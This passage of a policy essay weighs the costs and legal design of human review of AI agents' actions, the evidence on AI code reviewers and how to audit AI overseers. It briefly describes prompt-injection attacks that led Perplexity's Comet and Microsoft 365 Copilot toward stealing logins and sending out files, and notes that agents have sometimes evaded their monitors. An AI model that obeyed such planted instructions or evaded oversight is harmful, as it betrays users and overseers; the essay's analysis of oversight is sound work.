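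Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine tests, matched codes with simple software rather than AI, and didn't deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. The last point is fair, but patients could still have to pay the bill. Spending five minutes on each refusal would have taken about 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 100 full-time doctors over the two months. At an assumed $150 an hour, each review would have cost $12.50, which is probably worth paying if several hundred dollars are at stake.

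In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from its advice, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often fail to notice when an algorithm is biased. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for mistakes to the employees who use them.

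Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that tests support the proposed form of oversight. Much of his evidence concerns officials who receive a prediction about a person, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. Checking whether an agent has deleted the wrong file is easier, because the reviewer can find out the answer. But his demand for evidence applies equally to agents, since none of the laws above requires anyone to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

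The newer laws try to rule out review that amounts to only a signature. Lawyers at Fisher Phillips wrote in *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* that clicking "approve" on an AI recommendation probably wouldn't satisfy SB 947 as first introduced. *The oversight paradox* goes further and recommends that lawmakers require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

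### The two-person train crew

Governments sometimes require employers to use more people for a job than they would prefer. In April 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, required most trains to have at least two crew members. Railroads can apply to run some trains with one person if they submit a risk assessment.

The agency estimated that the rule would cost less than $10 million over ten years, mainly because most freight trains already had two people on board. The railroads objected that this left out the wages they hoped to save later with one-person crews. The rule's cost therefore depends on how many trains would otherwise have lost their second crew member.

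The benefits are even harder to estimate. In 2019 the same agency withdrew a similar proposal because it lacked reliable evidence that two-person crews were safer. Supporters of the rule often cite the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train parked by its one-man crew rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators couldn't conclude whether a second crew member would have prevented it. Opponents point out that many European trains run with only a driver.

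Suppose a second crew member costs $600 per trip, one trip in 100,000 ends in a $10 million accident, and the second person would prevent a fifth of these accidents. The benefit is then only $20 per trip. These figures are invented, but they show why an industry can afford a staffing rule that still fails a cost-benefit test. The actual crew rule took effect in June 2024 and was still in force a year later, while railroads were challenging it in the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

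A minimum crew size for locomotives is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the people on board. A similar rule for agents could require a minimum number of qualified reviewers on duty, based on the number of risky actions per hour. That would stop a firm from giving one person 10,000 documents a month, but it wouldn't make the reviewers pay attention, so the rule would also need a way to test their work.

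### What a rule for agents could require

The rule sketched here would apply to any firm whose agents take more than ten million actions a month. Its thresholds are assumptions, and a legislature would need evidence to set them.

A person would have to approve an action in advance if it could do serious harm, would be hard to undo and could wait. Examples are paying more than $10,000, deleting data that has no backup, giving someone access to a computer system, and sending personal data outside the firm. For dangerous actions that can't wait, people would set limits beforehand and review the actions afterwards, as they do under the market access rule for share trading. Each month, people would also review a random sample of 100,000 of the remaining actions.

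Reviewers would have to show that they could do the kind of work they were checking. They would need the authority to refuse an action, their pay couldn't depend on how many actions they approved, and they couldn't be the users who had asked for the task. Colorado's definition of review already includes training, authority and access to evidence, but not independence from the person who wants the result.

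The firm would have to allow an average of three minutes for each prior approval, and no reviewer could handle more than 120 a day. An average is better than a minimum per action because a reviewer needs ten seconds for some actions and half an hour for others. But a reviewer can satisfy any time requirement by leaving the screen open, and forced delays didn't help people find rare targets in the experiments that Becker and colleagues reviewed. These rules would mainly prevent impossible workloads like those at GMAC.

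The more important test would use planted errors, about one for every hundred items. An outside auditor would supply them so that the firm couldn't warn its staff. With around 11,000 planted errors a month, the auditor could estimate the team's detection rate to within about one percentage point. Each reviewer would see only about 22 a month, so a monthly score for one person could easily be wrong by twenty points. The law should therefore judge the firm by its team's results. It might require the team to catch half the planted errors at first and raise that standard if good teams did better.

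Firms would keep a record of what the agent did, what the reviewer saw and decided, and how long the review took. The agent must not be able to change this record. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, which would be a sensible period here too. The authority would also need figures every month rather than at an annual inspection. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews with civil servants, found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, while agents need continuous supervision.

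### What this version would cost

Suppose a firm's agents take a billion actions a month, and one in a thousand needs prior approval. Reviewers cost $90 an hour and spend one working day in ten doing the underlying job themselves to keep up their skill. Each action sent for approval waits ten minutes, and an hour's delay costs $20.

| Part of the rule | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Prior approval of 1 million actions, at three minutes each | $4.50 million |
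| Later review of 100,000 random actions, at five minutes each | $0.75 million |
| Planted errors | $0.05 million |
| Practice for reviewers | $0.59 million |
| Supervision and repeated reviews, at 15% | $0.88 million |
| Delay | $3.33 million |
| Total | $10.1 million |

The firm would need about 500 reviewers. The total cost would be about one cent for each of the billion actions, or around 0.2% of the monthly revenue implied by Reuters' report on Anthropic. A firm of that size could afford this, but a young company with as many actions and little revenue might not be able to.

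Whether the rule is worth its cost depends largely on how common bad actions are and how much harm they do. Prior approval accounts for most of the cost, at about $9.14 per action reviewed. If one in 470 of those actions is bad, the rate assumed earlier for a riskier group, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones, approval is worth its cost when a bad action does more than about $8,600 of harm. A mistaken payment of over $10,000 could do that much harm if nobody recovers the money. If only one in 10,000 actions is bad, the threshold is about $183,000, and the legislature should narrow the list of actions that need approval. The reviewers' records would provide evidence of how common bad actions are.

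A penalty deters a firm from skipping reviews only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the firm saves. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* describes a proposed version of that law with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120, so the penalty alone would deter employers only if the authorities caught more than 24% of skipped reviews. Skipping a $9.14 review of an agent's action saves much less, so a $500 penalty would deter it even if the authorities caught only one in 50.

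Colorado allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each skipped review counted as a violation, a million of them would bring the maximum to $20 billion, which few judges would impose. A rule for agents could instead set the fine at several times what the firm saved by skipping reviews. It could also require the firm to run fewer agents until its reviewers passed the test, which might worry a fast-growing company more than a fine.

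### Ways round the rule

A firm could bundle many actions into one. If an agent puts 1,000 payments into a single file and a reviewer approves the file in three minutes, each payment gets less than a fifth of a second of review. The law could prevent this by counting effects instead of commands, so that every payment, deleted record or new user counts separately. For code changes, the required time could rise with the number of lines. For harmless bundles, such as a thousand identical refunds, a reviewer could check the common rule and a few examples.

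If a law required human review only for payments above a limit, an agent could avoid review by sending $30,000 as four payments of $7,500, each below the limit. American banking law already addresses this problem for cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A rule for agents could likewise add together payments to the same recipient within a week and apply the limit to the total.

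Relabelling is harder to stop, because the firm itself often decides which actions are risky. The Claude Code team already uses an AI classifier for this. The random sample would partly check the labels. If the firm mislabelled a tenth of its million risky actions, the sample of 100,000 would contain about ten of the mislabelled ones. If it mislabelled 1%, the sample would contain about one, which a reviewer might miss. An accident would sometimes reveal a wrong label, so the penalty for mislabelling an action that then did harm should be much higher than for an ordinary violation.

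A firm may also claim that its AI only advised and that a person decided. Colorado's act doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, and California's corroboration duty depends on how heavily the employer relied on the system. A good test, suggested by the SCHUFA judgment, is whether the outcome nearly always follows the software's output. If managers accept 99.9% of a system's recommendations even after an auditor adds wrong ones, their employer can hardly claim that the managers are deciding for themselves.

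Some firms might move their agents abroad. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act also covers systems whose output people use within the EU, wherever the provider is based. Colorado's act similarly protects anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado a firm doing business there is evaluating. This works well for loans and dismissals, because the affected person is easy to locate, but less well for software that agents write abroad and a company sells everywhere. A country could make the importer keep the review records, but it would struggle to check whether they were genuine.

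If the required review cost one cent per action, few firms would save enough by leaving to justify the move. A much stricter rule might drive them out. Requiring five minutes of review for every action would cost the same firm billions of dollars a month, and the firm would either leave or stop using agents for most work.

### Liability, charges and caps

Strict liability would make a firm pay for the harm its agents did even if it had taken reasonable care. Each firm could then choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which might be human review, better software or using fewer agents. Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability also gives a firm a reason to limit how much of a risky activity it undertakes. A firm that pays only when it is careless has no such reason if it carries out the activity carefully.

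A revised EU directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent overpaid a supplier. A duty to review is more useful than liability where victims can't identify the firm responsible or the firm can't pay, because the duty applies before the harm happens.

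A charge on each unreviewed action would let firms decide which reviews were worth doing. In the earlier example of software for clinics, each review prevented $40 of harm, including $34 of harm to outsiders, so a charge of $34 per unreviewed update would give the firm a reason to review. But the government would need to know the risk of each kind of action to set such charges, and firms would have the same reason to relabel their actions.

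A flat charge on unreviewed actions wouldn't solve this. At one cent per action, the firm with a billion actions a month would pay $10 million a month, about what the reviewing rule costs. But no firm would pay 50 cents for a review to avoid a one-cent charge, so the firm would probably pay the charge and run slightly fewer agents. A charge also gives firms a reason to approve actions without checking them, unless somebody tests the reviewers.

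Caps on volume or speed are easier to enforce in some ways, because an authority could count the actions a platform runs without judging how attentive its reviewers are. A cap could keep the work within what a given number of people can check, and a compulsory delay would give them time to check it, but neither would make a firm review the actions. A general cap would also limit harmless calendar edits as much as dangerous payments. It would make more sense to add a test to the crew rule by capping only risky actions and letting a firm exceed the cap if it adds reviewers who have passed the planted-error test.

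I would combine strict liability with a narrow duty to review. Liability could cover the many small harms that victims can trace, and the duty could cover actions that are irreversible or that might cause losses too large for the firm to repay.

### Which kinds of infeasibility a duty can cure

A legal duty works best for review that firms have dropped under competition. In the earlier payments example, a $10 check prevented an average loss of $25, but a firm that charged for it lost customers to rivals that didn't check. If the law requires every firm to check, customers can't switch to a cheaper rival that doesn't. The duty also helps when a firm without competitors drops review because the harm falls on outsiders. Both firms in the two-firm table would support such a law, but a firm that was passing the harm on to others would have to be forced to review.

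If people can review agents' actions only when the agents slow down, a law can require all agents to wait for review. Requiring approval before every command would cut the output of the coding agent described earlier by two-thirds, so a legislature should require approval only for the few commands that could do lasting damage.

A legal duty can also make firms carry out reviews that cost more than they're worth, such as checking every calendar edit. A legislature might still choose to protect people even when that costs more than the measured harm, as Congress did with cotton dust, and it would then have to defend that choice openly.

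A law can require a person to approve an AI agent's action, but it cannot give that person time to read a share order that must reach the exchange within ten milliseconds, or the ability to judge a move that baffles every expert. In such cases, the person will sign without really reviewing the action. A law can instead forbid the action, require tests and limits beforehand, or slow down a whole market.

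## Whether AI overseers are unavoidable

Under the legal rule sketched earlier, people would review about 1.1 million of a firm's billion monthly actions, leaving 99.9% of them unread. Some writers conclude that AI must check the rest. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI agents will take a very large number of actions.
2. People cannot review them all.
3. Leaving actions unreviewed is unacceptable.
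4. Only AI can review the actions that people don't.
5. Therefore AI must oversee AI.

Emre Kazim's SiliconANGLE article contains most of these steps. He expects critics to object that having AI oversee AI is like trusting the police to govern themselves. He answers that the overseer must be separate from the agents it checks, that people must set its rules, and that the agents' actions must be logged and reversible. Requiring reversibility weakens his argument, because a firm that can reverse an action has less need to check it beforehand.

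The argument also assumes that AI overseers would be good enough. If some kinds of action are unacceptable without review, and an AI overseer misses half of the bad ones, perhaps agents shouldn't take those kinds of action at all.

### Whether agents have to act in such numbers

A firm can run fewer agents, or run them only on work that its staff have time to check. Even with this limit, agents may still save the firm a lot of time. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work. At fifteen minutes per fix, one person could check 800 fixes in 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At an hour per fix, the checking would take about five months, still far less than four years.

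The best reply is that one firm's restraint doesn't limit the others. This is a good reason to expect firms to keep running large numbers of agents, but it doesn't show that a firm or a government has no other choice.

Whether people could review all of AI agents' actions depends on how many there are. About 64,000 people could give a billion actions thirty seconds each, and a single rich firm could hire that many people, so it wouldn't need AI overseers at that volume. The claim that AI overseers are unavoidable is more plausible for actions that can't wait for human review, or that no expert understands.

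### Whether every action needs a review

Firms already leave most of what their employees do unchecked, and they can sensibly do the same with many of an agent's actions. Suppose one action in 47,000 goes wrong and fixing it costs $200. The expected harm is about 0.4 cents per action. A 50-cent human review would cost over a hundred times as much, and even an AI check that caught half of the mistakes would be worth using only if it cost less than about 0.2 cents.

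Many of the actions agents take are easy to reverse. According to The Decoder, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public service for developers. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so an agent's change to a file is usually easier to undo than a payment or an email.

For actions that a firm can undo, a random sample may be enough to find recurring mistakes. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that computer security made a similar change when engineers could no longer record all network traffic and began to record a sample, such as one packet of data in every 1,000. If an agent sets 5,000 prices wrongly, a sample of one action in 1,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If it leaks a database in a single action, the same sample has a 0.1% chance of including the leak.

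The best reply relies on that difference. A single mistake can do serious harm that nobody can undo. In March 2026 an agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone noticed, and nobody can delete the copies that people may have made in that time. Srikumar and Nguyen also report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Reversible actions can also become permanent, for example if a firm deletes its backups after thirty days and discovers the mistake later.

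Some actions therefore must be reviewed, but probably only a small share. If 1% of a billion actions a month could do serious and permanent harm, paying a reviewer $90 an hour to spend three minutes on each of those would cost $45 million a month. That is under 1% of Anthropic's monthly revenue, as implied by Reuters' report, but far more than most companies could afford.

### Oversight without an AI judge

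A firm can prevent a good deal of harm with controls that require no judgement by a person or an AI. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, stopped the AI systems they were testing from looking up the answers by running each one in a sealed-off environment whose only outside connection was to the service that runs the model. The systems could not search the web, so nobody had to watch for it. The tests also had limits of $4 and 60 minutes per task, which no task reached.

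Narrow permissions work the same way. An agent that compares suppliers' prices doesn't need permission to pay the suppliers. If it does need to pay them, a conventional program can block payments to any account that isn't on an approved list. A daily cap of $500 limits what one agent can spend, however badly it chooses, but a thousand agents could together spend $500,000 a day, so the firm also needs a cap on the total. Fixed rules can also make actions reversible. For example, a "delete" command can move files to a folder that the agent can't empty.

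Machine-checked proofs offer the strongest assurance when someone can state exactly what the software should do. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification, which took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write some proofs, which should reduce that work. People then have to check only the specification, as with the Lean proofs described earlier.

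Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints alone work only if people can predict how agents will fail, while monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. This is partly right. In 2025, hidden instructions on a web page directed Comet, an agent made by Perplexity, to the user's banking site to extract login details. A list of forbidden tricks might have missed that one, but a list of permitted websites would have kept the agent away from the bank even if nobody had foreseen the trick, because it blocks every site not on it.

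Such a list is less useful when the agent needs broad access to do its job. Another attack used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a user's private files. An email assistant must be able to read emails and files to be useful, but the firm could still require a person's approval before it sends a file to a new address.

Rules also can't measure the quality of an action they allow. A ban on selling below cost would have prevented some of the losses at Anthropic's vending machine, but no simple rule can determine whether a reply to a complaint is fair, so a person or an AI system has to judge that. An AI judge is hard to avoid only for actions that need such judgement, could do serious and permanent harm, and are too fast, too numerous or too difficult for people to review. Even then, a firm can avoid using one by not giving agents that work.

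### What Anthropic's code reviewer costs and finds

Code review offers some of the best evidence on how well AI overseers work, because researchers can test them on code changes with known faults. These tests use finished code, so they are only a rough guide to how well AI can judge an agent's individual actions.

When a developer proposes a change, Anthropic's reviewer sends several agents to look for different kinds of fault. Further checks remove false alarms, and the developer receives the remaining findings in order of severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic, and costs $15 to $25. According to *Code Review*, the product's documentation, customers can also have every revision reviewed, and they pay each time. At $20 per review, a first version and two revisions cost $60, the same as forty minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour.

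At that price, reviewing each of Anthropic's 30,000 daily code changes once would cost about $18 million a month, only slightly less than the $20 million estimated earlier for review by developers. Anthropic presumably pays less for its own product than its customers do.

Anthropic reports that the share of its code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer flagged issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but an engineer who ignores a mistaken comment may not bother to mark it. The reviewer once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

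The most informative result comes from a retrospective test in which Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of these bugs had got past the checks the company used at the time, so catching even a third would add substantially to human review. The result is poor evidence for replacing people, because the test doesn't show how many bugs the AI would have missed among those that people caught. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the automated review would have raised.

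By default, the product never blocks a change, even if it finds a serious bug, but customers can write their own program to block changes with serious findings. A change can also go ahead without an AI review if the review fails or the customer has reached its monthly spending cap. These settings are reasonable for a tool that helps a human reviewer, but a firm that used it instead of people would need to change them.

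### Independent tests of AI reviewers

All those figures come from the seller. The largest independent test, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had caught about half of the bugs during review and discovered the rest only after accepting the change. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original changes without telling them that there was a bug.

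The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Microsoft's Copilot tool, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. Most of the researchers are independent of Anthropic but work at Microsoft, which makes Copilot. They didn't test Anthropic's $15 to $25 product.

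Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 bugs from one large company's private code. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, so more of them could be found only with knowledge of the rest of the project. The test counted only known bugs, so it didn't measure how many false alarms the reviewers raised. Yang and colleagues conclude that firms can skip human review only for narrow changes that could do little harm.

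Other tests are less favourable. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, most of them using older models, on 174 known faults. The best found about a third. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful. People can therefore find a reviewer's comments useful even when it misses most of the faults, which is another reason to be careful with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 1% incorrect findings.

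Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 55 faulty and 35 correct code changes, each at three levels of effort. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests. Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the faulty changes. That figure may overstate the models' mistakes, because in 32 of the 55 faulty changes the fault concerned something the task may not have required. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

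Each review by Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three models, cost about 9 cents. But in 315 reviews of correct changes, the three models together rejected the change 27 times, or about 9% of the time. If a developer needs five minutes, worth $7.50, to deal with each false alarm, false alarms cost an average of 64 cents per correct change, over seven times the price of an Opus 5.5 review.

False alarms may also be more common in commercial products. Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real world PRs* reports that Claude Code found 51% of the known problems, but that only 23% of its comments were correct. Augment Code sells a competing product, which ranked first in the company's test.

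Finding a fault doesn't help if nobody fixes it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and finds that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted about 36% of the functional defects raised by CodeRabbit, another commercial reviewer. Some of the rejected suggestions were surely wrong, but developers may have ignored correct ones too.

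*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45% of the changes that only AI reviewed and 68% of those that only people reviewed. This is weaker evidence against AI review than it seems, since people may not have reviewed changes they didn't want.

### What it costs to check the overseer

A firm that relies on an AI overseer needs to know how many bad actions it lets through. People can find out by reviewing a random sample of the actions it allowed. If a share m of those actions is bad, the chance that n reviews find none is

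(1 − m)ⁿ ≈ e^(−mn)

This chance falls to 5% when m × n is about 3. So if people review n actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate (the share of allowed actions that are bad) is below about 3/n. The table gives the cost at five minutes per review and $60 an hour.

| Miss rate to rule out | Reviews needed | Cost | Bad actions per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
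| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $150 million | 100 |

A company of Anthropic's size could afford even the last of these, which is about 3% of its monthly revenue. But for a small firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a month, 300,000 reviews would be enough to check every action for three months. An outside auditor could combine samples from many firms that use the same overseer, as long as their agents do similar work.

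These costs hold only if the people checking the sample recognise every bad action. If they recognise only half, the firm needs twice as many reviews. If they can't recognise a certain kind of bad action, or if it leaves no trace in the records they see, no sample is large enough to catch it. AI agents have sometimes evaded the systems that monitor them, so hidden failures are a practical concern.

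A good overseer may also fail the test by bad luck. Suppose one in a million of the actions it allows is bad, a tenth of the permitted rate of one in 100,000. A sample of 300,000 allowed actions still has a 26% chance of containing at least one bad action. If it contains exactly one, the firm needs to extend the sample to about 474,000 actions and find no more bad ones to reach the same conclusion.

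The result may not last, either. If the agents and the overseer use the same model, an unusual situation could make them all fail together, possibly letting through thousands of bad actions in an hour after a year of clean samples. A firm should also repeat the audit after a major update to the agents or the overseer. Monthly audits at $1.5 million each would cost $18 million a year.

Planted errors can make the audit much cheaper. Suppose people check 30,000 random actions before the overseer filters them and find none that are bad, which implies that at most one in 10,000 is bad. An auditor then plants 300 bad actions and the overseer blocks them all, which implies that it misses at most 1%. Multiplying the two rates shows, with slightly less than 95% confidence, that at most one action in a million is bad and gets past the overseer. This audit costs about $150,000 instead of $15 million.

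The multiplication works only if the agents' own mistakes are no harder for the overseer to catch than the planted ones. They could well be harder if the agents and the overseer have the same blind spots. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, every model approved a faulty line of code because a comment and the author's description both presented it as correct. An agent that misunderstands its task and then describes its work confidently could mislead an overseer in the same way.

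Using models from different companies might reduce this risk, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In a study by Yang and colleagues, three combined reviews by the same OpenAI model found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught and 53.6% of those that people had missed. Combined reviews by three different models found 66.8% and 52.8%. Two of those three models came from OpenAI, so a more varied group might do better.

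### Necessary, cheaper, or a result of competition

"AI must oversee AI" can mean that AI overseers are necessary, that they are better value than human reviewers, or that competition will lead firms to use them. Which of these claims is supported depends on why people don't review an action.

| Why people don't review the action | What this supports |
|---|---|
| No amount of spending would make human review possible | AI overseers are necessary, if other controls aren't enough and nobody will give up the activity |
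| People could review it only if agents did less or worked more slowly | AI overseers are the better buy, if the extra work is worth more than the extra risk |
| Human review costs more than the harm it prevents | AI overseers are the better buy, if they prevent more harm than they cost |
| Firms have dropped worthwhile human review because their rivals did | Competition produces AI overseers |

Suppose a pharmacy wants an agent to answer customers' questions by phone. Each answer has to begin within about a second, so a pharmacist can't approve it first, and fixed rules can't catch all bad advice. If the pharmacy wants the agent to answer freely and also wants every answer checked before the customer hears it, an AI overseer has to do the checking. The pharmacy could do without the overseer if it had the agent read out only answers that a pharmacist has already approved and transfer all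 other calls to a person.

There is a stronger case that AI overseers are better value for money. In Yang and colleagues' test, human and AI reviewers together found 82.1% of the bugs, about ten percentage points more than the best AI reviewer alone. If the same rates held for ordinary code changes, a $2.97 AI review would be worth its price when a change carried more than about $4 of expected harm. Adding a $22.50 human review would be worthwhile only above about $220. In the earlier example, a typical wording change carried 40 cents of expected harm, too little to justify either review. A change to the automatic updater carried $200, which would easily justify the AI review but fall just short of justifying the human one.

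These thresholds are rough because they leave out false alarms and the cost of auditing the overseer, and because they rely on a set of bugs that the researchers chose so that people had caught about half. Human review would probably be worth more on a company's private code, where AI reviewers did worse. Still, the calculation shows how a good AI reviewer can make human review uneconomic even if people would catch some bugs that the AI misses.

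*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that human code review is now redundant. It claims that requiring people to inspect routine changes already costs more than it is worth, and that it is unstable to have agents write code and require people to review it. The paper draws on earlier studies instead of new data. Its claim about routine changes is plausible, but people added ten percentage points in Yang and colleagues' test, which is a reason not to call human review redundant where a bug could do serious harm.

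The claim about instability is partly a prediction about competition. Firms may well stop requiring human review because their rivals have, but a law covering all of them could keep it in place. Competition also gives firms little reason to choose the best overseer. Customers can easily see a product's price and how quickly it gets new features, but not how many bad actions its overseer misses. A firm under pressure might buy a cheap overseer and skip the $1.5 million audit that would show whether it works.
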